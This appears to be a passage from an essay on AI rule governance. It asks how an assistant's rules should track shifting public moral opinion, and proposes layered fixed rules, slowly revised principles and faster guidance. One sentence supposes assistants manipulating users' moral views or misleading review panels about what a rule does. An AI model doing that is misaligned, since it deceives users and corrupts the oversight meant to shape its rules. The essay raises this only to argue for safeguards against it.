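Predictability is a reason to change rules slowly and with notice, but not to keep them forever. Some people cite it when they argue that certain rules should stay fixed even if opinion turns against them. The legal theorist Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), counted constant change among the ways to fail at making law, because people can't plan around rules that keep changing. A hospital that builds its procedures around an AI assistant would have the same problem if the assistant's rules kept changing.

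Rights give a stronger reason not to follow a change in verdicts. If a person has a right not to be deceived by a machine, a survey in which 60% of people approve of deceiving her doesn't remove it. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that defeat ordinary arguments about what would benefit or please most people. Waldron replies that people disagree about which rights exist, so whoever fixes the list imposes one side's answer on everyone who comes later. It is also misleading to say that the public binds itself in advance with such a rule, like Ulysses at the mast, because the people bound later are often not the people who agreed to it.

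The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1980 that American courts should mainly protect the democratic process, such as free speech and fair elections, and leave most moral questions to voters. Revising AI rules to follow people's moral verdicts also depends on how those verdicts are formed. If assistants may manipulate users' moral views, or mislead panel members about what a rule does, the verdicts stop being evidence of what people think. Rules against such manipulation or deception should therefore not depend on verdicts that it could produce. Even someone who favors complete deference to public opinion has reason to accept this.

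A fixed rule rightly doesn't change when a panel member's verdict shifts because they are tired. But it also wouldn't have changed when doctors changed their minds about telling patients they had cancer. A permanent rule written in 1961 might still require assistants to hide cancer diagnoses today, which is a good reason to keep the list of fixed rules short.

### Telling progress from mere change

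A rule can follow moral progress and resist decline only if there is a way to recognize progress without assuming that the later view is better.

Peter Singer describes moral progress as an expanding circle, in which people come to give weight to the interests of strangers, foreigners and animals. This fits the abolition of slavery well, but not the change in the doctors' views, since they already cared about their patients. Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre look at the transition between two views. Roughly, they count a change as an improvement if people who hold the later view can explain what went wrong with the earlier one, in terms its holders had reason to accept, and the reverse isn't possible. The change in the doctors' views passes this test fairly well. Oken himself concluded that the policy of silence rested more on emotion and prior conviction than on evidence.

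Elizabeth Anderson, who has studied the abolition of slavery in Britain, argues that people with power over others tend to mistake their own interests for moral truths, and that they are more likely to correct the mistake when the others can openly challenge them. On her account, a change that follows such a challenge is more credible than one the powerful made by themselves. A developer could therefore check whether the people a rule affects most took part in the change, as patients did when they demanded to know.

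Critics of accounts of progress usually object that they favor the present, because each generation judges the past by its own views. Random drift alone can look like progress when judged this way. Suppose a society answers many yes-or-no moral questions, and each answer has a 10% chance of flipping at random every decade. Its answers from a century ago would match today's about 55% of the time, those from 50 years ago about 66%, and those from ten years ago 90%. Looking back, people would see steady movement toward their own opinions, although nothing had guided it.

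Tests of how a change happened are less open to this charge than tests of where it ended up, but they don't escape it, because people today also decide what counts as bias or a fair challenge. They are still useful if they can count against present views. For example, Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations rose for two decades and then slipped. Anyone who treats the latest view as better has to call both shifts progress, but someone who asks what people learned, and whether gay people had a fair hearing, could approve of only one.

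For a developer, these tests are probably more useful as questions for a review than as a formula, because ratings alone can't answer them.

### Slow principles and faster guidance

Because each position is right about some changes and wrong about others, a developer could apply them to different layers of a rulebook. A few fixed rules would prevent the gravest harms and protect the process that produces the verdicts. Broad principles would change rarely, in response to verdicts reached through deliberation. Guidance on particular kinds of cases would follow ordinary surveys more quickly, within limits set by the principles. Unlike OpenAI's levels of authority, which determine whose instructions prevail, these layers determine how fast a rule may change.

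Suppose a developer adopts the principle *Do not leave a user with a false belief about something the user has to decide*, and judges that it allows guidance to permit silence in 40% to 60% of a fixed set of test cases. Each quarter, the developer adjusts the guidance within that range to follow opinion. If opinion starts at 50% and rises by 2 points a year, the guidance reaches the 60% limit after five years, and the developer then needs to review the principle. If opinion turns back before then, the principle doesn't have to change.

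Periodic reviews let the guidance fall further behind opinion. If the developer reviews principles every three years and opinion reaches 60% just after a review, the guidance will be 6 points behind by the next one. Requiring two reviews in a row to agree would keep one unusual panel from changing the principle, but the gap could then grow to 12 points. That may be acceptable for a rule about eulogies, but it is much harder to defend when the outdated principle denies someone a right.

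The doctors' reversal would mostly fit in the faster layer. A principle such as *Act in the patient's interest* could have stayed the same from 1961 to 1979 while the guidance on disclosing diagnoses changed as doctors learned what patients wanted. But if patients have a right to the truth even when it harms them, the principle was incomplete, and better guidance would only have hidden that.

Guidance can also add so many exceptions that the principle governs almost nothing, even if each exception seems reasonable. At each review, the developer could have a model apply the principle to the test cases with and without the guidance, then ask a panel to judge the cases where the results differ. The panel should not see the current guidance, since otherwise the principle could drift along with it.

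Deciding which rule belongs in which layer is still a moral judgment that people may later reject. In Rawls's method, no principle or verdict is permanently exempt from revision. A developer who agrees could publish a procedure for changing even the fixed rules, requiring a long delay and the consent of people outside the company. No one has yet tested whether a layered rulebook follows legitimate changes better than a single set of rules with a moderate gain.
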